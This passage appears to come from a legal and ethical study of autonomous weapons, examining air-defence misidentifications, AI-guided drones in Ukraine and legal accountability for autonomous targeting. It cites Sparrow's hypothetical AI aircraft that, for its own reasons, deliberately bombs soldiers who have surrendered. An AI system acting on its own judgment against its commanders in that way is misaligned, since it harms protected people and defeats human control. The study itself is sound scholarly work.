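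### Seconds to stop a missile

In missile defence, the time limit depends mostly on how fast the missile flies and how far away it is detected. If a ship detects a missile flying just above the sea 30 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 33 seconds at 900 metres per second. The crew has to decide sooner than that because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

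Extra people can divide several incoming missiles between them, but they can't lengthen the time available for each missile. Seeking a second opinion may leave less time to decide, because discussion takes time. The decision is simpler than in a planned strike, though, because shooting down an unmanned missile is plainly lawful in most circumstances. It depends almost entirely on identifying the object correctly.

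The Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can fire automatically or wait for an operator's command. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew believed they were the target.

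The British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited contact with the wider air-defence network. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but had little practice in spotting false alarms.

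The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover many such weapons from around the world when they could have been limited to the threat expected from Iraq. People had chosen those criteria long before the Tornado appeared, with plenty of time to consider which friendly aircraft might fit them. The crew made the final decision to fire, but the broad criteria had already made that decision much more likely.

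On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system was showing a ballistic missile that did not exist, and officers ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they needed to fire. On his account, they thought they could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

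In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach might have made sense against a heavy missile attack, where hesitation could be fatal, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, software that misread even one friendly flight in 10,000 would mistake about four allied aircraft for threats. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

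The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats during that time.

The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew had to work that out from the data, and they told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. To see whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display, because the large screens didn't show the trend. The inquiry concluded that the crew misread the data because they were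 stressed and expected an attack.

The combat information centre of the Vincennes was full of people, and one of them called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged the remark, but it did not change the decision. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. Time pressure was therefore not the only cause, since Carlson reached the right answer in a similarly short time, though he was not in the middle of a gunfight.

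People accepted a wrong classification of the Tornado and misread correct data about Flight 655, and these mistakes killed the Tornado's crew and the airliner's passengers. In both cases, the most promising remedies were available well before the encounter: narrower criteria, working communications, a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing, and practice with false alarms.

### Why jamming favours drones that choose

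The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from the drone and sends commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. The link is most vulnerable near the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to jammers that protect the target, and often low enough for trees or hills to block the signal. If the pilot loses contact there, the force usually loses the drone without hitting the target.

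To get around radio jamming, both sides in Ukraine use drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. The pilot still has live video and can call off the attack until the last moment, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or snap.

Another solution is software that lets the pilot mark a tank on the screen and has the drone follow it after the picture disappears. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes earlier drones that still needed a person to choose the target but could then navigate under jamming and complete the strike. A person has decided to attack a particular tank, much as with many guided missiles, but can't call off the strike if a family's car pulls up beside the tank.

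Software that tracks a target the pilot has marked is technically close to software that selects targets itself. If a marked tank drives behind a barn, the drone must be able to find it again, and software that can do this may find a different tank. Where jamming begins several kilometres before the target area, the pilot never gets a picture in which to mark a target. The drone is then useful only if the pilot already knows the target's position or the drone can search for a target itself.

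Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy, but it doesn't force them to adopt it. Engineers can design a drone that turns back or crashes in an empty field when it loses contact. But a force that is short of drones and under attack will be reluctant to accept that waste.

Ukraine has reportedly tried letting drones attack without human approval. In June 2026, the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which a military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front. According to Glavnoe, they flew three to five kilometres to a designated section, then began searching for targets and attacking them. The unit had no video and no connection to the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian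 soldiers* (2026).

The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Based on what they showed, Kokhanovskyy said the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If he is right, these may be the first publicly acknowledged deaths from drones deliberately sent to find and kill people autonomously.

The evidence is thin. All of these accounts go back to Kokhanovskyy, who, according to Glavnoe, was not present at the trial. Nobody could watch the attacks, so the reported deaths were inferred from later observations by other drones, at a front where soldiers were also dying from other causes. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. He did say that the military never used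 the method more widely, which he would have little obvious reason to say if he were only advertising.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths as established and argues that it is impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted after a jammed mission. The second claim seems too strong. The piloted drones near Bakhmut provided some information, as did forensic analysis of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. But aerial pictures taken afterwards would not show whether one of the soldiers had been wounded or was trying to surrender when the drone found him.

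### Deciding before launch

If nobody can intervene after launch, officers can still limit the weapon beforehand by confining it to an area, making it switch off after a set time and restricting it to certain types of target. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences already work within narrow limits that a person has chosen in advance.

Limits on what a weapon can attack, where and for how long can preserve a human decision about an attack if the person who launches the weapon knows enough to judge everything it is likely to hit. Suppose reconnaissance finds six tanks in a field, with no civilians within five kilometres. An officer releases drones that will attack only tanks, only in that field and only for the next five minutes. She doesn't know which drone will hit which tank, but she has judged all six to be military objectives and has considered who else might be harmed.

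In the worst case, her information is out of date once the nearest civilians have had time to reach the field. People walking at 5 kilometres an hour would need an hour to cover the five kilometres, but a car at 60 kilometres an hour would need only five minutes. If the drones can search for six hours, she would need some other reason to think that civilians will stay away, such as continuing surveillance or a blocked road. Without one, she is guessing about most of the period in which the drones may attack.

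The type of target matters too. A tank stays a military objective, unlike the bus in the ICRC's example, but a soldier can become unlawful to attack within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. Limits on area or duration cannot settle in advance whether that will happen. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the people who sent the drones near Bakhmut chose a stretch of the front that may well have contained only enemy troops, but they had no way to spare a soldier who was surrendering.

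Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that operators who choose a category of target have not chosen a victim. That is true, but artillery crews often don't choose individual victims either, and a crew that shells an occupied trench has still decided to attack it. A more useful test is whether the officer can work out what is at risk from the category, place and period together. The officer probably can when approving attacks on "tanks in this field for the next five minutes", but not on "vehicles in this district until nightfall". An officer who approves the second has decided only to deploy the weapon.

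The limits also have to work in the conditions that made them necessary. Jamming often disrupts both satellite navigation and the pilot's radio link, so a drone may misjudge its position and cross a boundary without detecting the error. If the nearest village is one kilometre outside the permitted area, its safety depends on the drone's backup navigation. A time limit is more reliable because it needs only a clock. A limit on target types depends on how well the software recognises them. The Patriot's criteria for a missile were loose enough to include a British aircraft.

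Someone therefore has to find out beforehand how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, how far the drone drifts without satellite signals and when local people use the road. More staff do help with this work, because they can do most of it days before the launch. The officer who releases the drones may still have only a few minutes, but she can use them to check whether the field still looks as it did when her colleagues set the limits.

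## The case that no one answers for an autonomous weapon's unlawful killing

An officer can limit where, when and at what a drone may strike, but its software may still attack something nobody wanted it to. The best-known argument that no one would answer for such a killing is in *Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released in April 2015. They wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before any force had them.

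Their argument is about the responsibility of individuals. They accept that the responsibility of the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy to establish, and they expect civil suits against the military or the manufacturer to fail, mostly because of legal immunities. That leaves criminal law, which they value because punishing an individual can deter others and show the victims' families that a court has condemned someone for the killing.

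Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous" for weapons with no human supervisor and for weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. It sets no threshold, but its argument probably covers a weapon whose operator has two seconds to veto any of thirty attacks. The argument does not cover a weapon whose operator can review each target and has time to stop the strike.

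### The drone, the officer and the programmer

Suppose an officer releases a drone to hunt for ammunition trucks on a country road, and it attacks a bus carrying civilians. Human Rights Watch calls this a "criminal act", meaning an act that would be a crime if someone had done it with intent. A person is guilty only if they had the mental element the crime requires.

When an autonomous drone kills someone unlawfully, the drone is not guilty of a crime, because it has no intentions. International courts also try only human beings. Even if states changed that rule, a court could not punish a machine that cannot suffer or understand a punishment.

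The officer intended to destroy trucks. Human Rights Watch argues that he would be directly responsible only if he had released the drone in order to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. In its view, this holds whether a court treats the drone as a subordinate he never ordered to attack a bus or as a weapon he probably did not foresee hitting one. A prosecutor could still ask whether releasing the drone on that road amounted to intending an indiscriminate attack, but this would be hard to show if the drone had worked well before.

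The programmers and the manufacturer are further from the event. Someone who trained the software to recognise trucks may have known nothing about this road or the buses on it. Human Rights Watch thinks that, unless such people designed the weapon to commit crimes, punishing them would usually be unreasonable because they might not have intended or even foreseen the attack. Even if someone did have criminal intent, it could be difficult to prove. The officer and the programmers all gave the drone something like orders, and each could blame the others.

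Human Rights Watch considers this a new kind of gap because, until now, a person has always selected the target. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately machine-guns a bus, even if his commander knew nothing about it. When the drone selects the target, there is no equivalent person to convict.

This comparison is fair only if the soldier knew he was shooting at civilians. A soldier who honestly mistook the bus for a truck would also lack the intent for a war crime, and a drone's misclassification is closer to that mistake. Many wrongful deaths in war already have no culprit under the law. Autonomous weapons add to these cases when they replace soldiers whom a court could have convicted, such as one who suspected the vehicle was a bus and fired without checking. The drone can't suspect anything, so a prosecutor has to look for fault in the people who designed or deployed it.

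### Commanding a machine

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes that he did not order. Human Rights Watch gives four reasons why it would seldom solve the problem.

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An autonomous drone can't have the mental element a crime requires, so it can't commit one, and its commander has no crime to prevent or punish.

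The commander must also have known about the crime or had reason to know. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, held that commanders have reason to know when they have information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A commander who has received no such information is not liable for failing to look for it.

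To be held responsible, the commander must also have failed to prevent or punish the crime. No one can punish a drone, and he may be unable to stop its next attack if the radio link has failed, the drone acts too fast, or only specialists can reprogram it. For similar reasons, he may lack "effective control", a real ability to prevent or punish, whatever his formal rank.

Human Rights Watch leaves open whether an unlawful attack by one drone would put a commander on notice about every drone with the same software. It probably should. If a drone has mistaken a bus for a truck, every copy of its software will probably make the same mistake in similar conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence about the rest of the platoon. A commander who learned of the attack and then sent out identical drones would have been on notice. Human Rights Watch worries most about the time before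 any warning, when the drones could repeat an unlawful attack without anyone having a duty to stop them.

The commander could always prevent an attack by keeping the drone on the ground. Human Rights Watch replies in a footnote that doing so when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the weapon's advantages. That explains why a force would be reluctant to ground it, but it doesn't excuse a commander who foresaw a crime.

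The need for a guilty subordinate is the most serious of the four obstacles, but it arises only if the drone is treated as the subordinate. If the drone is treated as a weapon, the subordinate is the officer who launched it. His superior could be liable in the ordinary way if the officer committed a crime.

### What the officer decided at launch

A 2012 Human Rights Watch report concluded that there was no fair and effective way to hold anyone legally responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two military lawyers at the US Naval War College writing in a personal capacity, reply that a human must decide how to program such a weapon and when to launch it. They argue that the absence of a human from a particular engagement therefore doesn't mean that no human is responsible for it.

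Schmitt and Thurnher's main example is an operator whose weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and who uses it where the two are mixed. They consider this the war crime of indiscriminate attack. They would also hold liable a commander who ordered the attack, one who knew it was coming and did not stop it, and one who found out later and took no action against those responsible. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes would be liable too, as would a superior who should have known about the programming and let the weapon be used. Schmitt and Thurnher reject liability for a weapon's designers unless the designers made it specifically to commit a war crime.

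This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weapon's autonomy always shields its users. But Human Rights Watch also accepts that an officer who deploys a weapon to commit a crime is liable. The harder case is an officer who deploys a weapon that can usually tell a bus from a truck, hoping it will do so this time. Schmitt and Thurnher limit liability to people who "knowingly" use the system and to their superiors, and it isn't clear how much this officer has to know to be liable.

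Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) quotes and rejects their reply. It argues that fully autonomous weapons could by definition launch an attack on civilians "independently and unforeseeably", so the commander would not be directly responsible for an act he did not order. It also denies that deciding to deploy such a weapon amounts to deciding to attack. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the time of the strike, and an officer launching the weapon has only the programmers' and manufacturer's predictions of how it will react to those conditions. The paper argues that command responsibility does not solve the problem, because the doctrine concerns preventing crimes, while a machine's failure may be an accident or a design defect.

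Human Rights Watch defines these weapons by the lack of meaningful human control over individual attacks, but it doesn't follow that their attacks are by definition unforeseeable. The officer who released drones against tanks in one field for five minutes could foresee nearly everything they might hit, even though the drones selected their own targets. If the limits on another weapon's use were so wide that an attack was unforeseeable, a court could ask why the officer accepted them.

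On 15 November 2017, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the first meeting of the expert group in Geneva. She repeated the 2015 report's claim that existing mechanisms for legal accountability were "ill suited and inadequate" and gave no new reasons for it. The only difference is that the report referred to harm the weapons "might cause", while Wareham referred to harm they "would be likely to cause". Human Rights Watch had already strengthened the wording in 2016.

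### When taking the risk is a crime

The officer who hopes for the best may be reckless, meaning he knows of a serious risk to civilians and accepts it. Human Rights Watch mentions recklessness mainly in connection with civil suits, but it can also be enough for a war crime. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", as the crime requires, but that negligence is not enough.

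The International Criminal Court appears to require more than recklessness. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person must act with "intent and knowledge" unless the law provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that it might occur seems insufficient. The court's judges rejected recklessness as the general standard in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009, and in 2014 its appeals judges described the required foresight as "virtual certainty". Some lawyers still argue that recklessness is enough for particular crimes in the statute, such as "wilful killing".

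The statute also complicates Schmitt and Thurnher's main example, because it doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or that he launched an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive harm.

Whether the officer with the drones was reckless or virtually certain of the result depends partly on the software's error rate and the number of buses in the area. Suppose tests have shown that the software misclassifies one bus in 20 as a truck. The drones will scan each bus once and attack everything classified as a truck. If the errors are independent and there are *n* buses, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this software with a much better version.

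| Buses mistaken for trucks | Buses in the area | Chance of attacking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 40 | 87% |
| 1 in 20 | 200 | Over 99.9% |

An officer who knows that the risk is 87% and launches anyway would probably be reckless by the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. Before the International Criminal Court, he could argue that an attack on a bus was likely but not virtually certain. With 200 buses, he could no longer argue this, because an attack on at least one would be virtually certain, even though he can't predict which. It is unsettled whether judges would treat statistical foresight as knowledge, let alone as an intention to direct an attack at civilians. If the risk is 4%, a conviction in either court seems unlikely without other evidence against him.

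The calculation matters only if he knows the error rate. He has a better defence if nobody measured it or nobody told him, so a force that wants to protect its officers has a reason not to run the tests. The Yugoslavia tribunal's rule that commanders need not look for alarming information adds to that incentive. The Rome Statute may set a stricter standard, because it holds military commanders responsible for what they "should have known", but again only when forces under their command have committed a crime.

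Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably, while no one is watching, is unlikely to face prosecution under a law that requires intent tied to a specific attack. He is probably right about the International Criminal Court. But national courts can apply their own criminal law, which in some countries includes reckless or negligent homicide. The size of the gap that Human Rights Watch describes therefore depends on the court and on what the commander knew. It is widest when the court requires intent and the commander used an untested weapon without asking any questions.

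### Sparrow's moral argument

Someone may deserve blame for a killing even if no court can convict anyone, but *Killer Robots* (2007), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that sometimes nobody would. Human Rights Watch cites the paper on the impossibility of punishing a machine. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding the prisoners would be too great a burden.

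His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A force may fight with a weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly bear it if they could not predict or control what the machine would choose.
3. The commander can't fairly bear it if the machine's choice did not follow from his orders.
4. The machine can't bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
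5. No one else is a plausible candidate, so a force may not fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. He thinks people at war owe it to their enemies, at a minimum, to treat their lives as important enough for someone to accept responsibility for ending them. He compares the programmers of a highly autonomous machine to parents, who are no longer responsible for their child's choices once the child has grown up. The programmers may also have warned the military that the machine could attack the wrong people.

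Sparrow considers holding the commander responsible for accepting the risk that the weapon may go astray, as with long-range artillery. He rejects this because the more freedom the machine has to choose, the less fair it is to blame somebody else for its choices. If the machine itself could suffer and deserve punishment, it would be so much like a person that sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare no one. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to control every shot but are not fully responsible for what they do.

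The idea that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper of that name by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. People normally hold the user of a machine responsible because she knows how it behaves and can control it. Matthias pointed out that a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it works. Eventually neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, so he thought it would be unjust to blame either.

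Matthias's version assumes much less about the machine than Sparrow's. Sparrow's aircraft acts for reasons of its own, which no weapon in use is known to do, and far simpler devices meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Matthias's version requires only that nobody could predict the machine's behaviour, which might well be true of a truck-hunting drone. But much image-recognition software stops learning before anyone uses it. Engineers can test that fixed version, so its makers and users can learn a good deal about how often it fails and in what conditions.

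The premise about the commander is the easiest to dispute. A commander who uses a machine he knows is unpredictable is like a man who takes a vicious dog to a playground. The man did not choose which child it would bite, but nobody would call him blameless. A defender of Sparrow could reply that the commander is then to blame for taking a risk, not for bombing men who were trying to surrender. That difference resembles the legal one between recklessness and intent. It supports blaming him less than someone who ordered the bombing, but not clearing him of blame.

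### Shared blame and fewer deaths

Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time and rejects each because the killing was not fully that person's doing. Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility in an armed force is normally shared. Human soldiers also act within limits set by the people who train them, equip them and write their rules of engagement. Schulzke would divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions among its developers and the military and civilian leaders who decide how forces use it.

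On this view, several people may be responsible for the attack on the bus. An engineer might have tested the software only in good light, an official might have accepted an error rate of one in 20, and a general might have wanted the drones at the front by spring. The officer then chose a road with a bus route. Each of them could have prevented the attack without controlling the drone at the moment it fired.

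Shared blame is a better reply to Sparrow than to Human Rights Watch. Criminal courts don't combine four people's carelessness into one person's intent, so all four could deserve some blame and still be acquitted. Sharing blame also makes it easier for each of them to feel that the deaths were mostly someone else's fault. If all four took every reasonable precaution, there is no blame to divide, but then the deaths look more like a tragic accident than a wrong for which someone has escaped responsibility.

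The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman raised a different objection in 2013, arguing against giving up "real-world gains consisting of reduced battlefield harm" just to ensure that there is always a human to hold accountable. Human Rights Watch quotes the passage and replies that accountability is more than an abstract principle, because it deters future violations and gives victims redress.

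In a hypothetical year of war, human crews would unlawfully kill 100 civilians, and courts would convict someone for ten of those deaths. Autonomous weapons in the same battles would unlawfully kill 40, and no one would be convicted. Switching to them would save 60 lives but lose the convictions for ten deaths, which most people would probably accept. However, without the deterrent of prosecution, commanders might use the weapons more often or more carelessly, and the toll could rise above 40. The switch would still save civilian lives as long as the toll stayed below 100.

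Neither side has evidence for figures like these, but Human Rights Watch gives a reason to distrust any low figure from early use. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that a force could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but forces later used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that rarely kills civilians at sea or in a desert might kill many more in a town.

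Sparrow would reject this calculation because he thinks fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the killing, and saving lives can't make up for having no one. This is hard to defend if the difference is really 60 lives. The people the human crews would kill could fairly ask what they gain from the rule, especially if courts convict no one for nine in ten of those deaths.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

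The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 tests both arguments, because operators reportedly chose a petrol station and software chose the object to hit. The drone, a small model called Molniya, was heading for the station when it crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, by the *New York Times* reporter Kramer (2026). He attributes the details of what the operators and the software each chose to Ukrainian experts and military officials.

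Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see images of the terrain along its route and code showing the kinds of targets it was trained to recognise.

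Much of this comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not confirmed it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two drones that had failed to explode were its Jetson Orin model, but that doesn't establish what the computers decided. Kramer says a forensic team also examined wreckage from the deadly strike, though Meduza notes that this wreckage does not appear in the *Times* article.

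If the Ukrainian account is right, people made most of the decisions.

| Decision | Who apparently made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To send drones that no one could call back | People | No antennas or radio signals, according to Ukrainian investigators |
| To attack this petrol station | The operators | Ukrainian experts and officials, reported by Kramer |
| To make propane tanks a type of target | The people who trained the software | Ukrainian officials' reading of the code |
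| Which object at the station to hit | The software | Inference by the same experts and officials |
| To hit the wall | No one | Kramer's description of the crash |
| To continue once people were in view | No one | Inference from the lack of a link to an operator |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz had this strike in mind when he objected that choosing a category of target is not choosing a victim. But he also writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. That may be enough intent for the war crime of intentionally directing attacks at civilian objects. Under the Rome Statute, this crime doesn't require that the attacker chose a victim or that anyone died.

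The prosecutor would still have to prove that the station was a civilian object and that the operators knew it. Petrol stations normally are civilian objects, but one that regularly fuels army vehicles could be a military objective. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that the reason was unclear. If the officials are right, the people who chose the station may have committed a crime by launching the drone at it, regardless of which tank the software selected. The International Criminal Court set a partial precedent in 2024 when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and officers over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, on charges that included directing attacks at civilian objects.

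Charges for the three deaths would depend on what the operators expected. A petrol station in a city usually has people at it, so the operators would struggle to claim that deaths there were unforeseeable. The crash into the wall resembles a shell that falls short, since neither the operators nor the software chose it, and someone who shells a busy petrol station has to expect that some shells will hit the people nearby.

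The drone's autonomy removed one decision that a person might have had to answer for. Bubynets was running when the drone came down, according to Kramer. A pilot watching live video might have seen her and steered the drone away. If the pilot had seen her and flown on, a court could have considered that choice separately from the decision to launch. The missing decision matters most if the operators honestly believed that the station was supplying the army, because the launch might then have been lawful, and no one could cancel the attack when civilians appeared.

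Human Rights Watch's argument would fit much better if the operators had sent the drone to a military fuel depot, but it had drifted off course and attacked propane tanks behind a school. Nobody would have chosen the school, and a prosecutor would have to show that the operators knew the drone was likely to stray. The history of the Zaporizhzhia drones would matter in such a case. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing them in the city since May. If earlier drones had gone astray during those two months, the people running the tests may have had information alarming enough that they should have investigated.

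Sparrow's argument fits the strike poorly. It concerns an aircraft with its own reasons for killing prisoners, whereas Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". On the reported facts, the operators determined what counted as a legitimate target when they picked the station, although Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites analysts who think the strike left that to a machine. Nobody could fully predict which object at the station the software would pick.

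The people who trained the software are also in a different position from Sparrow's programmers. If Ukrainian officials have read the code correctly, they prepared the drone to attack propane tanks, though they may not have known which one it would attack. Nvidia's connection is much weaker. The company says that the computer is a consumer product for students, developers and startups, and that Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, though resellers do. Nvidia would not be liable under the standard that Schmitt and Thurnher apply to designers, because it did not design the computer to commit a war crime.

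The strike doesn't support the argument that AI weapons would reduce deaths either. Kramer reports that some experts would eventually like to require AI in weapons, because a drone that can see its target should be safer than an unguided bomb. That benefit depends on people choosing lawful targets. If they send the drone to a civilian petrol station, better recognition of propane tanks only helps them commit the crime.

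The larger obstacle to accountability in Zaporizhzhia is finding out who sent the drone. No published account identifies a unit or an operator. A piloted drone's radio signals can help investigators locate its crew, but this drone sent none. However, its computer was unencrypted and apparently contained a record of where people had sent it and what they had trained it to hit. That is better evidence of their intentions than a wrecked drone usually provides, though its makers could easily encrypt the next one.

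## Criminal liability of the person who approves a machine's recommendation

When software only recommends a target, a person has to approve the attack, so investigators can usually identify someone to investigate first. In the hypothetical strike on the two-storey building, the commander approved the bombing that killed two families. His approval therefore seems to close the accountability gap that Human Rights Watch describes.

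A war crime requires a mental element, and a commander who trusted the software may not have had it. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes a responsibility gap that arises both when an algorithm carries out the act and when a human does so relying on an algorithm.

### When an honest mistake is a defence

The main international rule is Article 32 of the Rome Statute, under which a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. To convict the commander of attacking a civilian object, a prosecutor would have to prove that he intended to attack one. If he believed the building was a weapons store, he lacked that intent. The score of 87 and the analyst's failure to object would help him show that he believed this.

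Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on faulty AI intelligence is a "reasonable mistake of fact", a stricter test than the article's. On the text alone, an officer who truly believed the score lacks intent, even if the officer was careless. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges are less likely to accept that an officer sincerely held an absurd belief. Reasonableness matters more under laws that punish negligence.

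A mistake about the law is usually no excuse. An officer who knowingly bombs an office full of payroll clerks can't normally defend himself by claiming he thought clerks were lawful targets. Software can hide this kind of mistake. If the people who labelled the training data counted clerks as fighters, the officer sees only the word "fighter" on his screen. The labellers misunderstood the law, but the officer has made a mistake of fact, which may clear him.

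The deaths don't settle whether the commander is guilty either. Corn (2024), in *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability*, points out that the Rome Statute almost always defines crimes of this kind by the attacker's conduct and not by the result. The commander would be guilty if he had knowingly bombed a home that turned out to be empty, and he may be innocent even though two families are dead. But Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find significant evidence that some "mistakes" are criminally culpable, although those responsible often escape accountability.

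### What to check before relying on a score

States negotiating the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain took it to mean everything practicable, taking into account the success of the operation. The treaty's official commentary describes this reading as too broad because it could put the mission ahead of protecting civilians, according to West (2024) in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*.

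West, a Canadian law scholar and former army officer, lists what a commander should know before relying on AI to choose targets:

- how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area
- how well the system distinguishes military targets from civilian ones
- how often its data is updated, and how it weighs old information against new
- how far it leans towards leaving ambiguous targets alone
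- whether it can exclude lawful targets that the rules of engagement protect, such as schools

In the hypothetical strike, the age of the data might have mattered most, since the families could have moved in after the software's last update.

West also thinks the law forbids a commander to rely on the software if the available analysts are better at distinguishing military from civilian targets. If the software is better, the duty of precaution obliges him to use it where feasible. This test is sensible, but few commanders could apply it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and no agreement on how much error is tolerable in a machine.

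The commander often has a score but no explanation for it. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes that an operator who can't explain why the system recommends a target should not be able to validate it. The operator would need to know what data the system uses, roughly how it reaches a result and what it tends to confuse, such as a rifle and a shovel, but wouldn't need to understand the code. The article also calls for realistic minimum review times.

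An unexplained score can still be useful, since commanders have long relied on informants who won't reveal how they know something. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US defence institute, Filler likens trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report. The comparison suggests a workable standard. Suppose an informant who has been right nine times out of ten names a building but gives no reason. A reasonable officer would look for a second source if the building will still be there tomorrow, but might act at once if the informant reported a launcher about to fire. By the same standard, a twenty-second review of a machine's recommendation to strike a building is hard to defend if the strike could wait.

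Breaking the duty to verify does not by itself make the commander a war criminal, because the Rome Statute doesn't list inadequate precautions as a crime. He could face several other charges, each with its own mental element. The table assumes a war between states, because the statute lists fewer war crimes for civil wars.

| Charge | Source | What a prosecutor must prove about his state of mind |
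|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians or civilian objects | Rome Statute | He meant to attack them and knew they were civilian |
| Launching an excessive attack | Rome Statute | He knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Attacking civilians | Case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal | He meant to attack them, or knew of a serious risk that they were civilians and accepted it |
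| Dereliction of duty | US military law | He knew or should have known his duty and at least negligently failed to perform it |

Changing a few facts about the invented strike changes which of these charges could succeed, and against whom.

### A commander who ignored the footage

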